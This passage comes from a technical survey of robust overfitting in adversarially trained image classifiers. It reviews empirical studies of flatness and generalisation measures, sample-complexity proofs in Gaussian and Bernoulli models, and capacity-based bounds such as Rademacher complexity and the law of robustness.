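| Adversarial weight perturbation | 43.1% | 54.3% | 53.6% |

At the end of training, weight perturbation reduced the gap from 52.1 to 11.2 points, mostly by raising training error. It lowered test error by 8.5 points at the end of training but by only one point with early stopping, which is a small difference for a test on 1,000 images. The method therefore mainly prevents robust overfitting.

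Wu and colleagues had judged flatness by eye, from plots of the loss. Stutz and colleagues measured it as the average rise in robust loss when the weights change at random:

E over ν [ max over δ of L(θ + ν, x + δ, y) ] − max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The random change ν to each layer can be up to half the size of that layer's weights. Setting this limit relative to the weights matters because rescaling a network can change its apparent sharpness without changing its predictions. Rescaling the same network up or down changed one common measure of sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix, from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936.

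Across the models tested, average flatness had a correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss, and flatness decreased as robust overfitting set in. The correlation was only 0.54 when flatness was measured under the worst change to the weights, which weight perturbation is meant to guard against.

Methods designed to produce flatter minima improved robustness, so the evidence linking flatness to robustness is more than a correlation. But these methods also stop the network from fitting its training set closely. Strong data augmentation and extra images do the same, and they reduce overfitting without aiming at flatness. The methods that target flatness may work because the minima are flatter, or the flatter minima may be a by-product of weaker fitting.

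### A test across 1,344 networks

Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, whereas studies of flatness and similar measures often compare a few dozen. They varied the network design, training method, number of attack steps, optimiser, batch size, data augmentation, use of extra data and early stopping. Robust generalisation gaps under ten-step PGD ranged from 0 to 70 points. They then calculated a wide range of measures on the training images and used Kendall's coefficient to test how closely each measure's ranking of the networks matched the ranking by gap.

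Controlling for training settings was difficult because the coefficients differed widely from case to case when only one setting varied. Much of that variation is unavoidable, since a setting with two options gives a single pair of networks, whose coefficient can only be +1 or −1. Kim and colleagues therefore preferred to hold one setting fixed and let the other seven vary, which is a much looser control. They also compared networks with similar losses on attacked training images. The table shows some of the results. A positive number means that the gap tends to grow with the measure.

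| Measure | All networks | Networks with similar training loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss under attack | −0.78 | −0.12 |
| Size of the loss gradient with respect to the input | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| Path norm (a measure of the weights' combined size) | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Rise in loss when weights change at random | −0.36 | −0.12 |
| Rise in loss when weights change adversarially | −0.07 | −0.12 |
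| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.10 |

Training loss under attack predicts the gap best, but this nearly follows from the definition of the gap, which is robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy. When the loss is low, robust training accuracy is high. Robust test accuracy never exceeded 65% in the study, while robust training accuracy ranged up to 100%, so differences in the gap came largely from robust training accuracy.

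The input gradient was the most reliable of the other measures. Its coefficient stayed between −0.31 and −0.45 whichever setting was fixed, and it also worked on more than 100 published models. Larger gradients went with smaller gaps, which is surprising because a larger gradient means that small changes to an image affect the loss more. Confidence may explain part of this, because very confident predictions shrink the gradient, as in gradient masking. Small gradients on training images can therefore be a sign that the network has fitted those images too closely.

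Some measures predicted the gap only under particular conditions. Boundary thickness, which describes how gradually predictions change between classes, predicted it for plain PGD training but not for the other methods. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms, another measure of weight size, had a coefficient of 0.18 overall and 0.37 when the network design was fixed. Dong and colleagues had already found that weight norms and loss curvature could be lower for networks trained on random labels than for those trained on true labels, so low complexity by these measures doesn't guarantee a small gap.

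Most measures of sharpness predicted the gap poorly, with coefficients near zero or negative. Among networks that fitted their training data well without early stopping, flatter ones tended to have larger gaps. These results differ from those of Stutz and colleagues partly because that study's main correlation was between flatness and robust test loss. Kim and colleagues also found that average flatness predicts robust accuracy better than it predicts the gap. The 1,344 networks included normally trained ones, and a network that fails under attack on both the training and test sets can be sharp without having a gap. Different definitions don't fully explain the disagreement, though, because Stutz and colleagues also found that flatter networks had a smaller difference between training and test loss.

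The study used only residual networks and a fairly weak attack. The study's results are a good check on claims that a single measure explains the gap, but a strong coefficient wouldn't show that changing the measure would change the gap.

### Perturbations that change during training

Adversarial training generates perturbed images by attacking the current network, so every weight update changes the images that come next. Tian and Mao tested whether those images become harder to generalise from.

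They saved a network at several points during PGD training and used each saved copy to perturb all the training and test images once. They then trained a new network from random weights, without adversarial training, on the perturbed training images and tested it on the perturbed test images. No attack targeted the new network, so its test error measured how difficult that fixed set of images was.

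On CIFAR-10, the fresh network's error rate rose from 3.6% for the 80th checkpoint to 23.89% for the 120th. Robust overfitting began between these two checkpoints. On CIFAR-100, the error rate rose from 19% to 48.99%. On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, it stayed low. Changing the strength of weight decay in the original PGD training raised or lowered the robust generalisation gap and the fresh network's error together.

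The low starting error of 3.6% may be partly an artefact. PGD uses the correct label to choose each perturbation, for test images as well as training images, so the perturbation can reveal the label. The starting error is no higher than a normal network's error of about 4% on unperturbed images, as one would expect if the fresh network were using such clues. Tian and Mao also found that the perturbations became smaller but pointed in more varied directions as training went on, which would make the clues harder to use. But losing these clues can't explain an error far above 4%, so the later images do seem to be harder to learn from.

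The experiment doesn't establish that this difficulty causes robust overfitting. A network that has memorised its training images probably has a more irregular boundary between classes, so attacks on it would need different perturbations for different images. The difficulty could therefore result from overfitting, or each could make the other worse. An experiment that kept the perturbations equally varied throughout training would help distinguish these possibilities.

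### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations could describe the same process. Once the learning rate falls, a network can fit the training images it hasn't learned to classify robustly, and one-hot labels, which assign all the probability to one class, push it to memorise them. The loss on those images becomes small, the minimum becomes sharper, and attacks on the network become more varied. Wei and colleagues' explanation fits too, because training with one-hot labels penalises features shared by several classes.

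Training with softer targets prevents most of the late fall in robust test accuracy, even when measured with AutoAttack, and including more hard images in a training set of fixed size makes the fall worse. The evidence is weaker that sharpness and changing perturbations are separate causes, since both could result from memorisation.

However, memorisation can't account for most errors under attack, because many remain even when a network sees each image only about once, as in Bartoldson and colleagues' experiment. Non-robust features may explain why accuracy under attack is harder to achieve. Without them, a network has to classify images using only the features that survive an attack, and it may need many more examples to learn those well.

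## Proofs that robust learning can need more data

A proof can settle whether a better algorithm would need less data, but only for data simple enough to describe exactly. Training experiments can't settle this, because nobody can try every algorithm. Schmidt and colleagues constructed a simple data distribution for which one training example is enough for high standard accuracy, but no algorithm can learn a robust classifier without many more.

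### The two-Gaussian model

Each input x is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 or y = −1. The classes have their centres at θ and −θ, and every coordinate also contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

x = yθ + σg, where g is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers

The learner doesn't know θ. The length of θ is about √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. The noise can be several times larger. A single coordinate is then a weak predictor of the class, but thousands of coordinates together predict it almost perfectly.

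A simple way to learn is to multiply each training input by its label and take the average, w = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The classifier then answers +1 when w·x is positive and −1 otherwise. Schmidt and colleagues proved three results for ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε, in which c stands for a different constant each time:

- If σ ≤ c·d^(1/4), a single example gives this classifier a standard error of at most 1%, with high probability.
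- Under the same kind of limit on σ, it has a robust error of at most 1% once n ≥ c·ε²√d, for ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. For smaller ε, one example is enough.
- If σ = c·d^(1/4), every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d) as long as n ≤ c·ε²√d / log d.

With too few training examples, no algorithm can achieve a robust error noticeably below one half, which is the error of a classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because the examples don't contain enough information. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as √d, while standard accuracy still needs only one example.

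### How the adversary merges the two classes

The proof of the lower bound treats θ as random, with standard Gaussian coordinates, and works out how much n examples reveal about it. By Bayes' rule, the learner's remaining uncertainty about θ is a Gaussian distribution centred on

m = n/(σ² + n) · z̄, where z̄ is the average of yᵢxᵢ

When examples are few and noisy, every coordinate of m is close to zero. Given what the learner knows, a new example of class +1 comes from a Gaussian centred on m, and one of class −1 comes from a Gaussian of the same width centred on −m.

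Suppose no coordinate of m is larger than ε. The adversary can then subtract m from every input of class +1 and add m to every input of class −1, which gives both classes the same distribution, centred on zero. If a classifier outputs +1 on a share p of that distribution, it is wrong on a share p of class −1 and a share 1 − p of class +1, so its average error over the two classes is one half for any p.

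Each coordinate of m has a standard deviation of √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d Gaussian numbers is typically about √(2 log d) standard deviations from zero. The adversary's shift therefore stays within ε as long as n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d). Schmidt and colleagues use 8 in place of 2 in the denominator, which keeps the shift within ε with probability at least 1 − 1/d. Since σ² is proportional to √d, this gives the bound above.

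The true class centres are still far apart after the attack. A typical coordinate of θ is about 1 and ε is at most ¼, so anyone who knew θ could classify attacked inputs almost perfectly. The learner fails only because its estimate of θ is too imprecise.

The adversary doesn't need to know the classifier, since the shift depends only on the training examples. The same shift works against every algorithm and on about half of all fresh inputs. Attacks on real networks often transfer from one network to another, and in this model they transfer even when the networks share no design flaw.

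### One, two and four training examples

A small calculation shows where the extra errors come from. For a linear classifier, the score of a fresh example in the direction of its correct label is ⟨w,θ⟩ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ⟨w,θ⟩ is the sum of the products wᵢθᵢ. The adversary can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The classifier is wrong when the result is negative, so

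robust error = Φ( (ε‖w‖₁ − ⟨w,θ⟩) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. Setting ε = 0 gives the standard error.

Take d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ equal to 1, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25. After one training example, each weight is 1 plus Gaussian noise of size 5:

- The average squared weight is 1 + 25 = 26, so ‖w‖₂ ≈ √260,000 ≈ 510.
- The noise mostly cancels when the weights are added up, so ⟨w,θ⟩ ≈ 10,000.
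- The standard error is Φ(−10,000 / (5 × 510)) = Φ(−3.92), or about 0.004%.
- The noise doesn't cancel in the absolute weights, which average about 4.07. This makes ‖w‖₁ ≈ 40,700, and the adversary can lower the score by about 10,170.
- The robust error is Φ((10,170 − 10,000) / 2,550) = Φ(0.07), or about 53%.

The exact figure depends on the training example and is usually between 45% and 60%.

The classifier resists every permitted attack on the training example itself. That example has a score of w·w ≈ 260,000, because the noise in the weights matches its own noise exactly, and the adversary can remove only 10,170. Robust training accuracy is therefore 100% and robust test accuracy about 47%, a robust generalisation gap of 53 points. (The similarity to the 54.2 points on CIFAR-10 is a coincidence of the chosen numbers.)

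Averaging over more examples reduces the noise in the weights. With two examples it falls from 5 to 3.54, and with four to 2.5.

| Training examples | ‖w‖₂ | Average absolute weight | Score lost to the adversary | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | 4.07 | 10,170 | 0.004% | 53% |
| 2 | 367 | 2.93 | 7,330 | under 0.00001% | 7% |
| 4 | 269 | 2.15 | 5,380 | practically zero | 0.03% |
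| Unlimited (w = θ) | 100 | 1.00 | 2,500 | practically zero | practically zero |

The score before the attack is about 10,000 in every row. Extra examples help because they remove random weights that the adversary can exploit. Those weights do little harm on ordinary inputs, so the classifier reaches excellent standard accuracy with far fewer examples than it needs to be robust.

The theorems don't cover these numbers. The proof that a few examples suffice requires σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32, which is about 0.31 here, and the lower bound applies only to n ≤ 0.02. So the 53% is the error of one learning method, and another might do better.

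### The extra cost depends on the data

In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, a simple trick removes the need for extra data to learn robustly. In this Bernoulli model, each coordinate xᵢ is +1 or −1. It equals yθᵢ with probability ½ + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise, where each θᵢ is also +1 or −1. If τ is at least c·d^(−1/4), one example again gives a standard error of at most 1%.

Linear classifiers again need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, at the values of ε where they can be robust at all. Once ε exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however many examples it learns from.

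A non-linear classifier can first replace each non-negative coordinate with +1 and each negative coordinate with −1. An adversary who can only change each coordinate by less than 1 can't change its sign, so this step restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has the same error with and without an attack.

For example, if d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each coordinate matches its class 60% of the time. After training on one example, the linear classifier gives fresh inputs an average score of about 400 with a standard deviation of 98, so its error on unperturbed inputs is about 0.002%. Every weight has size 1, so an adversary who can shift each coordinate by ε = 0.05 lowers the score by 500 and raises the error to about 85%. Thresholding the input first keeps the error at about 0.002% for any ε below 1.

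Schmidt and colleagues used the same idea in a fixed threshold layer, which helped their network on the nearly black-and-white images of MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. The layer has two channels, which compute max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)) for each pixel value x. If an adversary raises a black pixel from 0 to at most ε, both channels still output zero. At ε = 0.1, adding the layer brought the MNIST network close to the best published robustness, with no other change to its design or training algorithm.

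The original network could have learned such a layer, and fixing the layer in advance only reduces the range of functions the network can express. The original network therefore lacked data, not capacity. The theory predicts the contrast between the two datasets, but the prediction wasn't entirely independent of earlier observations, since Mądry and colleagues had already noticed that adversarially trained MNIST networks learn threshold filters.

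Later proofs describe more exactly how the cost depends on the data. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, found the best rate that any algorithm can achieve in the two-Gaussian model. They measured the excess risk, which is the robust error above that of the best possible classifier, and showed that it is of order

e^(−r²/8) · d/n

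up to a lower-order term in the exponent. Here r is the distance between the class centres after the adversary has pushed them as close together as the perturbation set allows, relative to the noise. Raising r from 2 to 6 reduces the excess risk about 55-fold for the same number of examples. Robust learning is therefore expensive when the attack removes most of the separation between the classes, and cheap when plenty is left.

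Robust learning of linear classifiers can need more data even when the classes do not overlap as Gaussian classes do. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers classes with a clear margin between them and compares the expected standard and robust errors after n examples. The standard error is at most of order 1/n, but for some such distributions the robust error is at least of order d/n. The ratio of robust to standard error therefore grows with d, faster than the √d in Schmidt and colleagues' model.

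### Why unlabelled examples are enough

In the worked example, one labelled input gives a classifier with a standard error of 0.004%, so it can label further inputs almost without mistakes. One labelled and three unlabelled examples therefore give about the same weights as four labelled ones, and a robust error of about 0.03%.

Carmon and colleagues proved that this works even when the first classifier is poor. Suppose it labels a share q of the new inputs correctly. Each correct label adds θ to the sum of labelled inputs and each wrong one subtracts it, so the new average is about (2q − 1)θ plus noise. As the number of inputs grows, the noise shrinks and the direction of the average approaches that of θ, which is enough because only the direction of a linear classifier's weights matters. If q is two thirds, the signal is a third of its full size, so it takes nine times as many inputs to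 compensate.

Their theorem requires only enough labels to reach a modest standard accuracy. The number of unlabelled inputs it guarantees to be enough is 72 times the number of labelled examples in their corresponding guarantee for ordinary learning. That factor is large but doesn't grow with d. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reach similar conclusions for the same model.

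Unlabelled inputs can supply the missing information because it is mostly about where the class centres are, and an input carries that information with or without its label. Inputs that belong to neither class add only noise. If only half of the unlabelled inputs are relevant, Carmon and colleagues' method needs about four times as many in total. This is a reason to filter a large collection of photographs before adding them to CIFAR-10, as Carmon and colleagues did.

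The inputs also have to be new. *Robust Alignment* (Wang et al., 2026) uses the same model to justify a training penalty. Its theorem is about fresh unlabelled examples, but the paper applies the penalty to altered copies of the existing training images. Copies of an image share most of its peculiarities, so averaging over them doesn't remove noise as the theorem requires.

### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

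The proofs so far compare robust error with standard error. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, instead compared the robust error of adversarial training with that of standard training, and found that adversarial training can do worse when there are few training examples.

In their model, the first coordinate of x is y·r/2, and the other d − 1 coordinates are noise with standard deviation σ. The adversary may change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first coordinate is therefore always right, even under attack. But with fewer than d − 1 training examples, a learner can also separate the training examples perfectly using the noise.

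Clarysse and colleagues studied the classifier with the largest margin, which is the one that gradient descent approaches in this setting. If the training perturbation has size a and the test perturbation has size b, its robust error is

Φ( −(r/2 − a)(r/2 − b) / (σγ) )

where γ is the margin that the noise coordinates alone provide on the training set. The error rises as a increases. Adversarial training makes the useful coordinate look weaker, and the classifier compensates by giving more weight to noise that separates the training examples but means nothing for new ones.

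One of their simulated settings had d = 1,000, n = 50, r = 12, σ = 1 and b = 4, for which γ is about 4.4. According to the formula, normal training (a = 0) gives a robust error of about 0.3%, while adversarial training with the same perturbation as at test time (a = 4) gives about 18%.

They found the same effect in image classifiers that had already learned general features from ImageNet. The classifiers had to tell water birds from land birds, and the adversary could darken or brighten the bird but not the background. With 20 training images and early stopping, the average robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after normal training. Adversarial training made the network slightly less likely to change its answer under attack, but raised its error on unaltered images by more. With enough training images, adversarial training gave the lower robust error. The same reversal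 occurred with motion blur, and on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the adversary could black out a square of 2 × 2 pixels.

All these attacks hide part of what identifies the object. With ordinary ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, adversarial training lowered robust error even on the smallest bird datasets. At an ℓ∞ radius of only 2/255, the normally trained networks failed on every test image. The result therefore applies to small datasets and visible changes such as shadows or stickers, and doesn't explain the gap on CIFAR-10 under the usual attacks.

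### From the models to real images

The proofs show that a dataset can be large enough for high standard accuracy but too small for robust learning. They also show that adversarial examples can exist without any fault in the classifier or its training. Neither conclusion requires images to resemble Gaussian data, because one counterexample refutes a general claim.

The lower bound does not settle whether CIFAR-10 itself is too small. It is an average over all possible θ, so it applies to algorithms that don't know in advance where the class centres are. In the worked example, a learner that assumed all coordinates of θ were equal would need only one training example to find the ideal weights, and would have almost no robust error. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that such prior knowledge could get around their bound, and that real images may be less noisy than the model's data. Convolutional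 networks already contain some prior knowledge about images, but nobody knows how much this reduces the extra data needed.

The bound is also weak at realistic sizes. With ε = 0.25 and the highest noise at which one example still gives a standard error of 1%, even the sharper form of the bound rules out robust learning from a single example only when d reaches about a million. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The growth with √d therefore doesn't show how many images robust learning on CIFAR-10 would need.

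In experiments, extra images raise robust accuracy, with or without true labels, which matches the direction of the models' predictions. This supports the models only to a limited extent, because almost any theory of learning predicts that more data helps. The threshold experiment is better evidence, because the theory predicted an improvement on one dataset and none on another.

Robust error falls much faster with more data in the worked example of the Gaussian model than in a large real network. In the example, doubling the training data from one example to two cuts the robust error from 53% to 7%. For a large network on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' formula gives an improvement of about 1.2 points for each doubling of an already large training set. Different parameters would slow the improvement in the Gaussian model, but in that model a linear classifier is already ideal and averaging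 is enough to train it. A real network also has to learn useful features and have enough capacity to represent them, and either requirement could keep its robust error high even with enough data.

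## Theories based on model capacity and the training algorithm

In the two-Gaussian model, the difficulty comes entirely from the data. With a neural network, the gap could also come from the set of functions the network can represent, or from the training algorithm that selects one of them. Theorists have studied both possibilities, mostly by proving bounds on the gap or on the network size needed to avoid it.

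### Uniform bounds and the extra dimension term

The classical approach is to limit the gap for every function in a class at once, so that it doesn't matter which one training picks. One tool for this is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit coin flips:

Rad(H) = (1/n) · E[ max over h in H of Σ σᵢ h(zᵢ) ], where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

If a class of models can match every pattern of coin flips on the n training examples, good training results alone are no evidence of good results on new examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, the generalisation gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses, which measures how well they can match random coin flips, plus a small term for sampling noise. The same bound holds under attack if the loss on each example is defined as the highest loss in its perturbation set.

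Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, calculated how much an ℓ∞ adversary adds for linear classifiers whose weights have an ℓ2 size of at most W:

Rad(under attack) ≤ Rad(without attack) + εW√(d/n)

They also proved a lower bound that matches this up to a constant. The extra term arises because the adversary can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and that sum can reach W√d when only the ℓ2 norm is limited to W. If the limit applies to the sum instead, the factor √d disappears. For neural networks with limited weights, they proved a lower bound that also contains ε√(d/n).

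The extra term is too small to explain the gap on CIFAR-10. With d = 3,072, n = 50,000 and ε = 8/255, it is about 0.008W. The complexity without an attack is about 0.1W, because it depends on the length of the images, which also grows with √d. For a fixed W, the attack raises the bound for linear classifiers by less than a tenth, whereas the measured robust gap was eleven times the ordinary one. Fitting attacked images may require larger weights, but that would raise both terms.

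Yin and colleagues tested the theory on linear classifiers trained on 1,000 MNIST images. They resized the images to 196, 784 or 3,136 pixels, keeping each image's ℓ2 norm the same, and the robust generalisation gap grew with the number of pixels. However, each fourfold increase in pixels also halves the pixel values, so the same ε is twice as large relative to them. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights reduced the gap, both for linear classifiers and for a small network. In Rice and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the same kind of penalty did worse than early stopping.

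### Why a true bound can be uninformative

A uniform bound has to hold for the worst function in the class. Dong and colleagues used TRADES to train a network to almost 100% robust accuracy on random labels. No classifier can predict random labels for new images better than chance, so with ten classes its accuracy on them would be 10%, a gap of about 90 points. A bound that depends only on the network's design and the number of images is the same for random and true labels, so it can't guarantee a gap below about 90 points for the true labels, even if the actual gap is 54 points or zero.

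Considering only networks with small weights can improve such bounds, as can taking account of how confidently the network classifies its training examples. But Dong and colleagues found that weight norms could be lower after training on random labels than after training on true ones, so small weights alone don't identify the networks that generalise.

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) describes the existing bounds on generalisation under attack as vacuous in many settings. Some later bounds replace the loss under attack, which is hard to compute, with a larger loss that is easier to analyse. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that these later bounds don't limit the robust generalisation gap. They can still limit robust test error, but only relative to the larger loss on the training set, which may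 be far above the robust training error.

### Robust learning outside the class

Uniform bounds can also fail when robust learning is possible. The standard measure of a class's capacity is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points it shatters. A class shatters a set if it contains a classifier for every way of labelling the points with two labels. If the VC dimension is finite, ordinary learning succeeds by picking any classifier in the class that fits a large enough training set.

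Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this rule can fail under attack. Their construction starts from m points whose perturbation sets don't overlap. Each classifier in the class outputs +1 everywhere except at a few points, each in the perturbation set of a different one of the m points. No two classifiers share an exception, so the class can't shatter even two points, and its VC dimension is at most 1. Yet for every subset of the m points, some classifier is vulnerable on exactly that subset. A classifier's robustness on the training points therefore can't be used to predict its robustness on the others.

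Montasser and colleagues extended this construction to obtain a class of VC dimension 1 for which no "proper" learner is guaranteed a low robust error, however many examples it is given. A proper learner must choose its classifier from the class. The result holds even though the class contains a perfectly robust classifier for each data distribution in the proof.

The difficulty disappears if the learner may combine classifiers. In the basic construction, a majority vote of any three classifiers answers +1 everywhere, because at most one of them answers −1 at any point. Montasser and colleagues proved that a similar method works for every class with a finite VC dimension V. It trains robust classifiers on many small subsets of the data and takes a majority vote among a selection of them. If a perfectly robust classifier exists in the class, the number of examples needed for a robust error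 of a is at most of order

V · V* / a, up to logarithmic factors

where V* is a related quantity, the dual VC dimension, which is always below 2^(V+1).

The theorem holds for every distribution and every perturbation set, but it doesn't predict how large the gap will be for a particular network. It also requires an unrealistic number of examples. The VC dimension of a neural network typically grows at least in proportion to its number of parameters, so for a network with tens of millions of parameters, the guarantee would need far more than 50,000 images. The bad case also depends on a class constructed to produce it. Yin and colleagues cite a proof by Cullina and colleagues that for linear classifiers, an attack doesn't raise the VC dimension.

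### Networks too small to be robust

Even with unlimited data, a network can't learn a robust rule that it is too small to represent. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) compared the network size needed to resist attacks on a training set with the size needed on new data. They studied ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and assumed that the two classes are too far apart for an attack to move an example from one to the other.

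For N training examples with d values each, a network with about N·d parameters, up to logarithmic factors, is large enough to withstand every permitted attack on the training set. For CIFAR-10, N·d is about 154 million. For new data, they proved that some distributions require at least on the order of

(2ε)^(−(d−1)/6) parameters

to bring robust error below a fixed constant. Here ε describes the distance between the classes, and the adversary's radius is somewhat smaller. With ε = 8/255 and d = 3,072, the formula gives about 10⁶¹⁵.

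In the hard distributions, a plane separates the two classes. The inputs form a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, and the last coordinate puts each grid point slightly above or below the plane, according to its label. An ordinary classifier only has to check the last coordinate. But the adversary can move any point across the plane, so a robust classifier has to work out the label from the point's position on the grid. If the labels follow no pattern, the network must in effect store them all, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with d.

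Real images are unlikely to be this irregular, because similar images usually show the same kind of object. Another theorem in the paper shows that if the only assumption is that the classes are well separated, even ordinary accuracy without an attack can require an exponentially large network. Yet networks of moderate size classify CIFAR-10 accurately, so its images must have structure that these worst cases lack. Li and colleagues warn that this theorem doesn't account for such structure.

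They also considered data that vary in only k directions, with k much smaller than d. The required model size is then exponential in roughly k instead of d. They cite work that reduced MNIST images to about ten dimensions. With k = 10, d = 784 and the usual MNIST radius of 0.3, their lower bound is less than one parameter, so it doesn't exclude a model of any size.

The theorem also guarantees only a modest gap. The proof sketch uses a robust error of 10%, so a network that fits its training set perfectly under attack would have a gap of at least 10 points on the hard distribution, compared with 54.2 points measured on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power explains low robust test accuracy in practice. The benefit from larger networks is consistent with this conjecture, but the theorem can't establish it for real images.

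### Accurate on clean data, robust only on the training set

A further question is why adversarially trained networks remain accurate on unperturbed test images if they memorise their training set. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, describe a function that does both:

f(x) = yᵢ, if x lies within the perturbation set of a training example xᵢ
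f(x) = the answer of an ordinary accurate classifier, everywhere else

This function correctly classifies every training image under every permitted attack. On new images, it is as accurate as the ordinary classifier and as easy to fool. If a moderately sized network can represent the ordinary classifier, about N·D extra parameters (where D is the input dimension) are enough to approximate this function. A classifier that is also robust on new images can need exponentially many parameters. Li and Li suggest that adversarial training may learn the memorising function because it needs far fewer parameters.

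Real networks are less extreme. If the ordinary classifier were Raghunathan and colleagues' normally trained network, the combined function would have a gap of 96.5 points, compared with 54.2 for their adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network must have learned a good deal that carries over to new images under attack, though this lowered its standard accuracy.

Li and Li also proved that gradient descent can reach this kind of solution in a simplified setting. Each input consists of several patches, one containing a signal of size α whose sign gives the label, and the rest containing random noise. The adversary can change only the signal, by an amount δ just below α. Training a two-layer convolutional network then goes through three phases:

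- The network learns part of the signal, enough to classify unperturbed inputs.
- Learning of the signal stalls, because the attack leaves only α − δ of it in the training examples.
- The network memorises the noise in each training example until it resists the attack on all of them.

At the end of training, standard test error and robust training error are close to zero, while robust test error is at least about one half. The gap between robust training and test error would then be about 50 percentage points or more, close to the gap on CIFAR-10, but with two classes it means the network does no better than guessing under attack.

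In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network had 100% robust training accuracy, 98.5% standard test accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy. However, the attack was too strong to be a fair test. With α and δ both set to 10, the adversary could erase the signal, so no classifier could have exceeded 50% robust accuracy.

Their experiments with real images give clearer evidence about capacity. On MNIST, the three smallest of five networks were accurate after normal training, but under adversarial training they learned to give the same answer for every image. On CIFAR-10, widening a residual network tenfold raised robust training accuracy from 64.2% to 99.6%. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) offers a related explanation for normal training, in which networks fit simple features first and ignore complex robust ones, so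 robustness can suffer when perturbed data are harder to fit.

### The law of robustness

Even a network large enough to fit its training data may have to do so with a function that changes steeply between nearby inputs. The Lipschitz constant K measures this steepness: moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most K·r. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as merely fitting them. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives the law as

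K ≳ a · √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. Here p is the number of parameters, and a is how far the training error falls below the level of the noise in the labels. Keeping K constant therefore takes about n·d parameters.

The law assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, as high-dimensional Gaussian data do, which means that a smooth function has almost the same value on nearly all inputs. For inputs of length about 1, its values typically vary by only K/√d, so it can barely fit random noise in the labels. The chance that one fixed function fits the noise in n labels by a margin of a is roughly e^(−nda²/K²). A network with p parameters can represent about eᵖ noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms. One of them is likely to fit the noise only if p is at least about nda²/K², which rearranges to the law.

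For CIFAR-10, n·d is again 154 million. The networks in Bartoldson and colleagues' comparison had up to 366 million parameters, so the law doesn't rule out that networks already in use could fit the data smoothly. The law also concerns how steep a function is anywhere, which differs from robust test error because a function can be steep in places that no attack on a test image reaches.

*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* relaxes several assumptions, for example by allowing several outputs and dependent training examples. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers arbitrary bounded distributions. A bound of this kind, in which K must grow at least as n^(1/d), is very weak for images. With 50,000 images of 3,072 dimensions each, n^(1/d) is only about 1.004, and it barely grows as more images are added.

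Bubeck and Sellke left the connection to robust generalisation open, and *Does Order Matter* addresses it for squared loss. Let σ² be the part of the test loss that comes from unpredictable noise in the labels, R the training loss without an attack, and ρ the attack's radius. Then

robust generalisation gap ≥ σ² − (√R + Kρ)²

No function can have a test loss below σ², with or without an attack. On the training set, an attack can change a smooth function's output by at most Kρ, so if the function fits the training labels closely, its training loss stays low even under attack.

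This guarantees a gap for smooth functions that fit the noise, but it doesn't explain why attacks make the gap larger. Without an attack, the same argument gives a gap of at least σ² − R. Increasing ρ only weakens the guarantee, whereas measured gaps grow when an attack is added. The σ² term is also probably small for CIFAR-10, where most labels are clear. The paper also shows that the n^(1/d) limit on K keeps its order when the analysis covers the whole class of functions, but depends on the attack's radius when the analysis covers only functions with low loss.

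### Stability and training time

The theories above barely account for training time, yet robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaks during training and then falls. Stability analysis includes training time directly. It compares two training runs on datasets that differ in a single example. If the resulting networks always have nearly the same loss on every input, no single example has much influence, and the expected generalisation gap is small.

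If the loss is convex and smooth in the weights and the steps are small, two normal training runs whose training sets of n examples differ in one example can have their weights pushed further apart only by updates on that example. Each run uses it in about one step out of n, so after T steps of size α the weights are at most about 2LαT/n apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights.

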